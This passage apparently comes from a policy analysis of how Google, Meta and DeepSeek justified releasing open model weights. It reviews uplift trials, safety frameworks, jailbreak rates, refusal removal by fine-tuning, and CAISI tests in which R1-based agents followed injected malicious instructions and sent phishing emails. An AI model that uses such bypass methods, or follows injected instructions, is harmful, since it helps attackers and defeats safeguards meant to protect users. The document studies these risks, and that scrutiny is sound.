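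The claim of a negligible effect is also missing, as is any discussion of irreversibility. Google could still have pointed to larger open models. The June 2026 ranking it printed had seven entries for open models above Gemma 4 31B, each with at least 744 billion parameters. But models of that size need many data-centre processors, while Gemma 4 31B fits on one, and compressed versions run on home graphics cards. Google told developers in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, that they could adapt the models on "even your gaming GPU". If a small model answers nearly as well as much larger ones and far more people can afford to retrain it, releasing it could add risk even when the larger ones are already available.

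### What the Frontier Safety Framework required

Google introduced the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for dangers of this kind, in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and alert thresholds that prompt closer review before a model reaches those levels. The first Gemma was released before the framework existed. The Gemma 2 report does not mention the framework, although the model underwent similar tests.

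In the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports, Google wrote that its testing upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Outsiders cannot check this, because Google did not say which capability levels it had checked or how close the models came to them. It did publish a separate report for its hosted model Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

The framework may not have required much more. In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published two weeks after Gemma 4, Google wrote that it "may" check models behind the frontier for significant gains in ability, to decide whether they need a full assessment.

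Version 3.1 also sets out how Google could publish the weights of a model that had reached a critical level for misuse. Google would first have to judge that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it could take into account any similarly capable models with few safeguards that were already public. It would normally also have to protect the weights from theft. Because that requirement cannot apply to published weights, the framework lets Google decide instead that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

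This is close to the 2024 argument, except that it now covers models that have already reached a danger threshold. The first condition still limits what Google can release. But it partly depends on a comparison with other public models, so it becomes easier to meet each time any developer releases a more dangerous model.

### From use restrictions to Apache 2.0

Before Gemma 4, Google released the models under its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which banned the purposes listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy. People who distributed derivatives could add terms only if these did not conflict with Google's. The first version also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest Gemma, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed on the day of release. Willison disliked this because protection from unwanted updates is a good reason to run a model yourself, but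 he then found that such clauses were not uncommon. The update clause was the closest thing Google had to a way of recalling an unsafe model, and it depended entirely on users' cooperation.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models for any purpose. The trade article *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4* described the new licence as an answer to developers' long-standing complaints about Google's control. Google wrote that it had listened to feedback and wanted to give developers complete control over their data, infrastructure and models. The announcement did not discuss how the change would affect the risk of misuse.

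The central argument from 2024 still holds after the licence change, because Google had never claimed that its terms would stop a determined attacker. But Google had told the NTIA that the custom licence would help to mitigate harmful uses, and that "open" should not always mean completely unrestricted terms, and it gave up that safeguard with Gemma 4. The loss matters most for people who take contracts seriously. If a company sold a harassment tool built on an earlier Gemma, Google could accuse it of breaching the terms, whereas with Gemma 4 it would have to rely on the general law.

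Google's usage rules still cover people who use Gemma 4 through Google's own interface, according to a reply to Dawid_M in the thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on the company's developer forum. But Google can already monitor those users and cut them off.

Willison's complaint was about the licence and did not address the safety case. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), a review by an Irish research group, assessed the public summary of the model's training data and rated it higher for transparency than for usefulness. A detailed summary could help outsiders judge whether a model had learned from hazardous material, but it would not show what someone could make the model do. To check Google's claims about hostile fine-tuning, outsiders would have to fine-tune Gemma themselves, and they would have no scores from Google to compare with their own.

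## Llama 3.1 to Llama 4: human trials and risk thresholds at Meta

Google defended Gemma by pointing to stronger models that people could already use. Meta could not make that argument as easily when it released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Meta's launch-day post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), called the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, the "first frontier-level open source AI model". Meta had trained it with almost 50 times as much computation as the largest Llama 2, and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released.

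Meta therefore tried to measure what the model would add. It ran two uplift studies. In each, people attempted a harmful task, in a simulation or on paper, with and without Llama. Both studies included an internet-only comparison, which Gopal and colleagues' 2023 experiment lacked.

### The hacking trial

Meta's main paper on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), covers the hacking trial in one paragraph. Most of the detail comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), which Meta published the same day. The trial was one of the tests in CyberSecEval 3, which cover eight security risks.

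The participants were 62 volunteers from among Meta's employees. Half counted as experts because they had hacked professionally, in competitions or for a qualification. The other half had technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each person had an hour to break into a practice computer on the training site Hack The Box, using a search engine but no language model. They then had an hour to break into a different one, using both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers randomised which computer came first so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the result.

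Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: identifying the services the target was running, finding a weakness, using it to run commands, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's leader checked their claims against a record of what they typed.

| Result with the model, compared with the internet alone | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 6% fewer |
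| Average time for phases reached both times | 9 min 12 s shorter | 1 min 44 s shorter |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

No novice took full control of either computer. One expert was relieved that the AI was "as bad as I am" at these challenges.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value of 0.34 means that if the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the novices' would appear in about a third of such trials. A 22% gain for inexperienced attackers would matter if it were real, but the study was too small to tell whether it was. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was "smaller than preferred" and that results varied so much between people that they could detect only large effects. They called the uplift negligible in the main text, but wrote more cautiously in the appendix that "sound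 conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or some bias had produced the novices' improvement.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, which adds to the uncertainty. People may have learned techniques in the first hour that helped them in the second, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Others may have rushed the second hour because the session overlapped with their next meeting, which would hide some of the model's help. Giving half of each group the model first would have balanced these effects.

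The targets were also easy by Hack The Box's standards, so the study provides little evidence about experts attacking well-defended systems, where a model might help more or not at all.

The trial did handle refusals well. Participants used a version of the 405B model that Wan and colleagues called "unmoderated", which presumably means it did not refuse requests. If so, the weak result reflects how much the model could help them, and an attacker could not have gotten more help just by removing refusals.

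### The weapons trial

In the second trial, pairs of people had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control pairs could use only the internet. The rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and look things up in several hundred relevant scientific papers.

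Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on four stages: obtaining the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. They considered the plan's scientific accuracy and detail, how well it would avoid detection, and how likely it was to succeed. To reduce bias and disagreement among the specialists, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing those of others. It then combined each plan's scores into a single figure.

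The Llama Team found no significant uplift, either across all the pairs or when the 70B and 405B models and the chemical and biological scenarios were each analyzed separately. After checking the results with outside specialists, Meta concluded that there was "a low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

The design has several strengths. Meta tested the model with tools attached, as a determined user would run it, and the library of papers included some of the specialised material such a user might collect. Participants also had six hours, more than Gopal and colleagues allowed.

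Meta published too little detail for readers to judge how much the null result means. It wrote that a preliminary study and a power analysis showed its sample was large enough. A power analysis estimates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Meta did not report that effect size, the number of pairs, their average scores or the margin of error. A null result from a trial that could detect only a doubling of the score would be much weaker evidence than one from a trial that could detect a 10% improvement.

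Meta also did not say whether it had switched off refusals for this trial. This matters more here than in the hacking trial because the chat model gave unsafe answers about "indiscriminate weapons" too rarely to measure in Meta's separate tests of 13 kinds of harmful content. If participants used that version, they may have gained little because it refused to help. A downloader who removed the refusals might then do considerably better than Meta's participants did.

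### From no significant uplift to low risk

In its launch-day post, Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either area. "Meaningful" is a stronger word than the statistics support. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce it, which depends on the number of participants as well as on how much the model helped. Whether an effect is meaningful depends on how much harm it could cause. A small study can miss an effect large enough to matter, and even a small effect would matter for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

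Averages may also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose access to a model raised a pair's chance of writing a workable plan from 1% to 3%. The average score would hardly change, and a trial of a few dozen pairs would probably produce no workable plan in either group. Yet across thousands of ill-intentioned users, the number of workable plans would triple. Such a change might show up sooner in the scores for individual stages, which Meta did not publish.

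The trials may also have overstated the danger. Specialists may rate a plan highly, but people without training often fail when they try to carry it out in a laboratory. In the hacking trial, the baseline was a first hour in which participants worked without any language model. This was stricter on Meta than the usual test of marginal risk, because real attackers in 2024 could already use other chatbots.

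On balance, the trials gave better evidence than Meta or Google had published for any earlier open release. Their results suggest that Llama 3.1 probably did not turn novices into competent attackers within a few hours. The trials do not show how much a patient group could achieve over several months. Meta also did not say beforehand what level of uplift would have led it to keep the weights private.

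### The missing attacker

Meta also did not report fine-tuning the models to make them better at causing harm. In several other tests, Wan and colleagues used models that complied with harmful requests. In one, Llama 3.1 405B tried to persuade a simulated victim, played by another language model, to open a malicious attachment or give away company secrets. Human graders gave it an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. In another, the model tried to carry out a ransomware attack by itself on a computer with known weaknesses. It was good at finding open ports and services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

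These tests covered the capabilities the model already had. Wan and colleagues warned that users might build better hacking agents by fine-tuning the model, writing better prompts or connecting it to other software. They cited Google research in which better software around hosted models had raised scores on an earlier version of CyberSecEval by up to 20 times. They left fine-tuning for specific risks to future evaluations, which is a serious gap for an open release. OpenAI tried this kind of fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss in 2025.

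Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) objected more broadly that, as far as the centre could tell, Meta had tested only the version it had carefully trained to be safe, even though researchers had already stripped the safeguards from Llama 2. The centre, which was campaigning for minimum safety standards in US law, accused Meta of running "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system", but gave it credit for voluntarily testing for catastrophic risks.

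The criticism is partly wrong, because the hacking trial used an unmoderated model. The centre relied on the main technical report, which leaves this out, but the more detailed paper mentions it. The criticism still holds for biological weapons, because Meta published no evidence that it had tested a version without refusals. The centre was also right that people would use open weights to find new abilities in the model. Meta's tests of existing abilities could not rule this out.

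OpenAI later made a different mistake about the same release. In its account of earlier open-weight models, it said that Meta reported refusal rates for Llama 3, but it left out both human trials.

### Red teaming and Llama Guard

Apart from the trials, Meta's safety work mostly concerned people who would use the model as published. Its red team "focused on prompt-level attacks", which it considered more realistic. The team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, and that fictional scenarios, role play and mixing languages could bypass refusals. Meta used these findings to improve its safety training.

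Those results are useful to a company that runs Llama as a customer service chatbot, but they matter little to someone who can fine-tune the refusals away.

The same limit applies to Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released with Llama 3.1. It checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and flags content in categories such as violent crime, hate and weapons. Across Meta's tests, it reduced unsafe answers by 65% on average. When it screened both requests and answers in English, the reduction was 86%, but refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled.

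Like the optional safeguards for Llama 2, Llama Guard protects only the services whose operators choose to run it. Meta directed its advice to developers and to cloud companies that host Llama, and Wan and colleagues expected them to adopt it as good practice. Adoption would make misuse through ordinary Llama services harder, but it would not show that modified versions are safe.

### The 2025 framework

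Meta released Llama 3.1 without saying what result would have stopped the release. It gave a partial answer on 3 February 2025, when it published its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), a policy on catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta had promised such a policy at an AI summit in Seoul the year before.

The framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as small groups with little skill obtaining known biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta describes how an attacker might bring it about and tests how far a model would help. The answer puts the model at one of three levels:

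- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift. Meta may release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not make the attack possible. Meta does not release it, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" the attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without this particular model. If Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development.

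Meta had campaigned for open release, so its acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release was an important concession. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed the acknowledgement but found omissions and ambiguities in Meta's document.

The risk levels are less strict than they appear. Meta wrote that evaluation science was not yet good enough to define significant uplift with numbers, so experts would judge it case by case and senior managers would make the final decision. Meta also defined an uplift study as a comparison with existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Including other AI models made the baseline easier to satisfy than the one in Meta's 2024 hacking trial, and allowed it to rise with each new release. The standard for critical risk has a similar weakness, because two equally dangerous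 models might both fail to qualify as unique.

The framework also applies only to models at or beyond the frontier. One passage includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the glossary includes only those that exceed them. Under either definition, an open model slightly weaker than the best hosted models could fall outside the policy, even if it were the most capable model that anyone could download and retrain.

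Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly and that its tests would account for how it planned to release them. It would prepare the test version to reflect the tools and software an attacker might attach to it, but the passage does not mention changing the weights by further training. Meta's examples of safeguards include filtering misuse and blocking users in particular places, neither of which it could enforce on a downloaded model.

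### Llama 4

Two months later, in April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Their model card contained much less about dangerous capabilities than the Llama 3 paper. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta described expert-designed evaluations and red teaming but gave neither scores nor a conclusion. For cyberattacks, it reported tests of whether the models could automate attacks and exploit vulnerabilities, and concluded that they did not plausibly enable a catastrophe.

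In the Llama 4 model card, Meta did not report a human trial or a version that it had fine-tuned as an attacker would. It also did not place the models at one of its framework's three levels. Llama 4 was the first major release after Meta published that framework, and readers could not see how Meta had applied the framework.

### Testing for modification in the 2026 revision

Meta then became less certain that it would publish its strongest models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as it worked towards superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the risk of using the model in Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

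At the same time, Meta revised and renamed its policy. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, directly addresses hostile fine-tuning. When considering whether to release weights, Meta says it will assume that attackers can change the model's behaviour "through continued training". It may also test a version trained not to refuse, and it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of what the model could do. The earlier framework did not mention any of these measures.

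This is close to the test critics had wanted for Llama 3.1. It covers added skills as well as removed refusals, and Meta promised to give the model suitable tools and plenty of time to work.

Some of the new thresholds are numerical. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high risk until harder tests are done, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. For open-weight models, Meta also runs these tests after fine-tuning.

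Meta also changed the comparison with existing tools, so that an outcome now counts as new if people could not achieve it with existing resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". Other companies' models no longer raise the baseline at this step, although the definition of an uplift study still includes them. A model can also reach the high level by contributing substantially to an attack, which is a lower standard than uniquely enabling one.

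But Meta relaxed its rules for models that reach a threshold. For high-risk models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". In both cases Meta has to show that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

That rule is reasonable for a hosted model but very demanding for open weights, if Meta applies it as written, because the safeguards would have to survive continued training, as Llama 2's refusals did not. In Meta's example for biology, a result is acceptable if the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests in a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% when the tester uses common attacks. Those scores would not show how a derivative behaves once its owner has trained it to comply. Meta added that it might require more where the form of release increases the risk, but gave no figure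 for open weights.

Under another clause, minor fine-tuning or new tools do not change a model's risk level, and the modified model keeps at least equivalent safeguards. Meta can follow that rule for its own versions, but it cannot make people who download the model keep the safeguards.

### Muse Spark Open and the strongest models

Meta soon applied the revised policy to Muse Spark 1.1, an updated version of its flagship model, and published its evaluation on 9 July 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached the high-risk threshold in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It released the model because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

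A month later Meta returned to open weights. It released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also called for lower US barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones.

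In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Zuckerberg made a different case for openness from the one in Meta's test reports. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argued that concentrating AI in a few institutions would itself be dangerous. This is a serious argument, particularly about governments and large companies abusing a monopoly. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because giving everyone the same model does not give potential victims a defence against a pathogen. Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some open source models", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, but did not commit to releasing all of them.

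On 15 October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, apparently the promised version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model had met its framework's thresholds for release. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and in the post Meta tells developers which software to use to train it further.

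Meta does not explain in the post how it got from July's finding to October's decision. Extra tests may have shown that the model was below the high-risk threshold even after hostile fine-tuning, in which case the additional safety training was a precaution. If the model was above the threshold, the release depended on safeguards that had to withstand retraining, and Meta would need to show that they did. Meta gives no scores in the post and does not say whether it carried out the domain-specific training that its April framework required for open releases. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Because the full report comes after the weights, outside experts cannot challenge it while Meta could still decide against the release.

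Meta had already released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3, in early September. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, describes it as Meta's most powerful model yet. Six weeks later Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model, so it had presumably kept the weights of 1.3 private. Like Google, then, Meta in late 2026 publishes strong models but holds back its strongest. Its delay is much shorter than Google's, however, since the first open Muse Spark came within months of a version that Meta could not clear without safeguards.

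## DeepSeek from V3 to V4: what the developer published and what others tested

Google and Meta both argued that their releases were acceptable, though sometimes on weak evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek published almost no such argument with V3 and R1, the two models that made it well known. It added a safety report eight months after releasing R1, but the best results in that report depend on a filter that does not come with the weights.

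### V3 and R1 at release

DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024 and reported that it performed about as well as leading hosted models such as GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's design, hardware and training in detail but has no section on safety. Its chapters on pretraining and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to converse and follow instructions) report no tests of misuse, dangerous capabilities or hostile fine-tuning. The passage on training data describes adding mathematics and code and removing repetition, but does not mention filtering out hazardous material.

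The only safety score in those chapters measures V3 as a judge of other models' answers. V3 scored 87.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. The score shows that V3 could usually tell a safe answer from an unsafe one, but not whether its own answers were safe.

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, which reasons at length in writing before it answers. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has sections on training, results, failed experiments and future plans, but again none on safety. In the last stage of training, though, DeepSeek did reward R1 for harmless responses, and the reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

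DeepSeek also reported that this safety training lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7%, below the older V3's 68.0%, mainly because it refused some of the questions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without the safety training. DeepSeek had therefore seen in its own model, as outsiders had in Llama 2, that safety training can stop a model from using knowledge it still has. It did not discuss what would happen when someone trained a copy to answer again.

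Alongside R1, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained only with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Like the Llama 2 base models, R1-Zero had no refusal training to remove. Its answers were often hard to read and mixed several languages, which limited its appeal.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short standard software licence. It lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the model, as long as copies include the copyright and licence notice. It has no list of prohibited uses and disclaims liability for what users do. Google, by contrast, kept its use restrictions on Gemma until April 2026.

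DeepSeek treated modification as a benefit of the release. It published six smaller models made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1's help. It wrote that reinforcement learning would improve these models considerably and left that work to other researchers. DeepSeek reported the six models' scores in mathematics, science and coding, but no safety results for them.

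### R1 as a modified version of V3

R1 is itself a derivative, which DeepSeek made by further training the V3 base model it had published the month before. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. V3's competitive programming rating was 1134, and R1's was 2029. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of the extra training at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of training V3.

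Few outsiders could have done the same for that price in January 2025, because the figure leaves out the expertise and failed experiments. But DeepSeek then published the method. R1 is probably the clearest example of why tests of a released model go out of date. If a careful developer had stripped out V3's refusals in December 2024 and measured everything the model could do, the results would have badly underestimated what people could get from the same weights a few weeks later.

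The example is limited evidence about dangerous abilities, because DeepSeek's method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The method may also work for some hacking tasks, since a program can check whether an attack on a practice machine succeeded. It is much less suited to teaching a model how to grow a virus, because someone has to do the laboratory work to find out whether the model's advice was right.

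### The safety report of September 2025

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek now warned that people could fine-tune a public model in ways that compromise its built-in protections, and that better reasoning could help a jailbroken model produce dangerous plans that are more workable. A new supplement reported safety tests of R1.

DeepSeek ran many of these tests twice, with and without the risk control system that it uses on its own hosted service. The system first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with 11 safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer. The standards cover hacking and controlled biochemicals, as well as bad language, stock tips and compliance with local policies.

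DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3, so a business could build a similar filter. But the filter is separate software, so only the results for R1 without it apply to a downloaded copy.

| Test | R1 with filter | R1 alone | GPT-4o (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests: safe responses | 89.3% | 35.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions: unsafe responses | 8.5% | 25.2% | 22.0% |
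| DeepSeek's questions combined with jailbreaks: unsafe responses | 4.3% | 85.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek's questions in 50 languages: overall safety score | 85.9% | 74.2% | 75.2% |

The jailbreak test shows the largest difference. DeepSeek randomly combined its questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the combined prompts, compared with 36.4% for V3. With the filter on, the service rejected 87.3% of the requests. The filter therefore provided nearly all the protection, and someone running R1 at home would not have it.

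The HarmBench score exaggerates the danger because R1 did especially badly on copyright. It would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", for example, which counted as unsafe. The average over six public benchmarks understates the danger. DeepSeek reported an average of 95.0% for R1, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gave a separate score without the filter only for HarmBench. Using that score lowered R1's average to 85.9%.

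DeepSeek also wrote that R1 performed "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, it gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, a lower rate than any other company's model in the comparison. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of all the models tested.

DeepSeek acknowledged that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because local copies lack a risk control system, and it advised developers who offer services based on R1 to add one. It also deserves credit for publishing such unflattering numbers.

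But DeepSeek tested R1 only against attackers who type prompts. It did not test a fine-tuned version, although it had just warned about fine-tuning. Its own questions covered 28 topics, including terrorism and cybercrime, and it used GPT-4o to grade the answers as safe, unsafe or refused. These grades do not show whether an unsafe answer was accurate enough to help anyone. DeepSeek did not measure uplift or name a score at which it would have kept the weights private, and the weights were already public by then.

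Academic researchers had found similar weaknesses months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that the released R1 model answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. The researchers also used R1 to write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small Gemma and Llama models.

### R1-1776 and other derivatives

Others began modifying R1 long before DeepSeek published its safety tests. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version it had trained to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The training resembled anti-refusal training, but for political topics.

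Many people would call this change an improvement. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission to make it, DeepSeek could not have stopped it, and no one can tell from DeepSeek's measurements of R1 how R1-1776 behaves. All three points would also be true of a derivative made for fraud.

A model can be modified without fine-tuning. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes building new "Chimera" models by combining the weights of models that DeepSeek had already published. Very large models can also be fine-tuned. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how to further train all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on a cluster of Huawei processors. This takes data-centre equipment, but only one team needs to have it if that team shares the modified weights.

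### CAISI's tests of R1 and V3.1

The best-known outside evaluation came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

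According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. It still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those using US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

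CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to the model a downloader gets. They are less fair as a comparison between companies, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 are hosted models whose developers can add filters. gpt-oss would be the fairest comparison because it is also open-weight, but NIST gave a single jailbreak figure for the US models.

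CAISI also had an interest in the outcome. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include representing US interests abroad and ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the findings by saying that "American AI dominates". The announcement listed security failures alongside complaints about cost and about answers that echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives.

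This is a reason to read the comparison carefully, but bias does not explain the main result. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, published the same month, gave 85.9% for R1 alone. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different models, but both showed that R1's refusals were easy to bypass.

CAISI did not report fine-tuning any of the models. Its jailbreak results matter most for people who lack the skill to retrain a model, because someone who can remove the refusals does not need a jailbreak. The risk from modified versions depends more on how capable the model is once it complies. V3.1 was less capable than the best US model, which solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

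### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek's later models became better at using tools. DeepSeek promoted V3.2 as the first model to build reasoning into tool use, and V4, released in 2026, can handle a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Anyone who downloads V4 can connect their copy to tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two ways of giving V4 Pro, the larger version, access to search results. On 196 easy factual questions, the model gave the better answer 110 times when it directed its own searches and 43 times when it used a simpler retrieval system.

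CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026, again by running the weights itself. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the best US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

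CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of 285 difficult hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also solved 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. These three models were hosted, so the strongest model that people could already download would be a better comparison for judging how much risk V4's release added. The higher scores of models already on sale could otherwise be used to argue that the release added little risk.

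The eight-month gap is also an estimate of the NTIA's "policymaking runway" for open models. That is little time to prepare, and the actual runway may be shorter, because NIST reported no results for a version of V4 fine-tuned for hacking. NIST's evaluation also did not cover safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the safety research group FAR.AI, found that the unmodified V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request on DeepSeek's official service, but that its safeguards almost always failed under deliberate attack.

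On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model that it reported was better than V4 Pro. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) described the model's design, speed and lower prices, promised to help the open-source community run it, and invited organisations with about 2,000 processors to discuss large deployments. The announcement does not mention misuse, safety testing or hostile fine-tuning. The weights carry the MIT License (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). In October DeepSeek released an updated version that it said completed tasks faster (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*).

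The launch also showed that DeepSeek has much more control over its hosted models than over the weights it has released. It retired V4 Flash from its service the same day and planned to redirect all requests for V4 Pro to the new model from 14 September. Neither step affected anyone who had already downloaded V4.

### Chinese and US rules on open releases

The R1 safety report comes closest to legal duties in its description of the risk control system, where one of 11 standards requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. DeepSeek applies that standard to its own service but has no way of applying it to other people's copies of the model.

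Some ideas about open weights in China are stricter than DeepSeek's. The developer Z.AI and Concordia AI co-wrote a framework in which they ask developers to consider fine-tuned versions of their models. DeepSeek's R1 safety report does not cover fine-tuned versions.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed controls that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. But open-source technology would be approved automatically, according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. They thought much of the reaction was overblown, and reported a view that the ministry may be more concerned about foreign companies buying Chinese start-ups. If the rule takes effect in that form, it would give DeepSeek little reason to test modified versions of its models, though the government could tighten it later.

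The US Department of Homeland Security took a different approach the same month, issuing an order that restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert pointed out that it is unclear how the order treats fine-tuned versions, or other companies' models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. R1-1776, for example, is an American company's product, but nearly all the information it encodes comes from DeepSeek's training.

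### Leaving safety to whoever deploys the model

DeepSeek's advice to add a filter puts much of the responsibility on whoever deploys the model. There is a good case for this, because a company that offers a chatbot knows its users and the laws it must follow, which DeepSeek cannot. A tutoring site for children and a firm that tests computer security need different rules, and DeepSeek pointed out that deployers can write their own safety standards into the filter.

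Openness also has benefits. DeepSeek argued that small models made from R1 help communities that cannot afford large amounts of computing power. It also published its methods and some of its failures, which helps researchers more than releasing weights alone would. Because the weights were public, CAISI could run V4 Pro on rented machines and find that it was weaker than DeepSeek's figures suggested.

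The argument fails when the person deploying the model intends to cause harm, because a fraudster who runs R1 privately will not install a filter.

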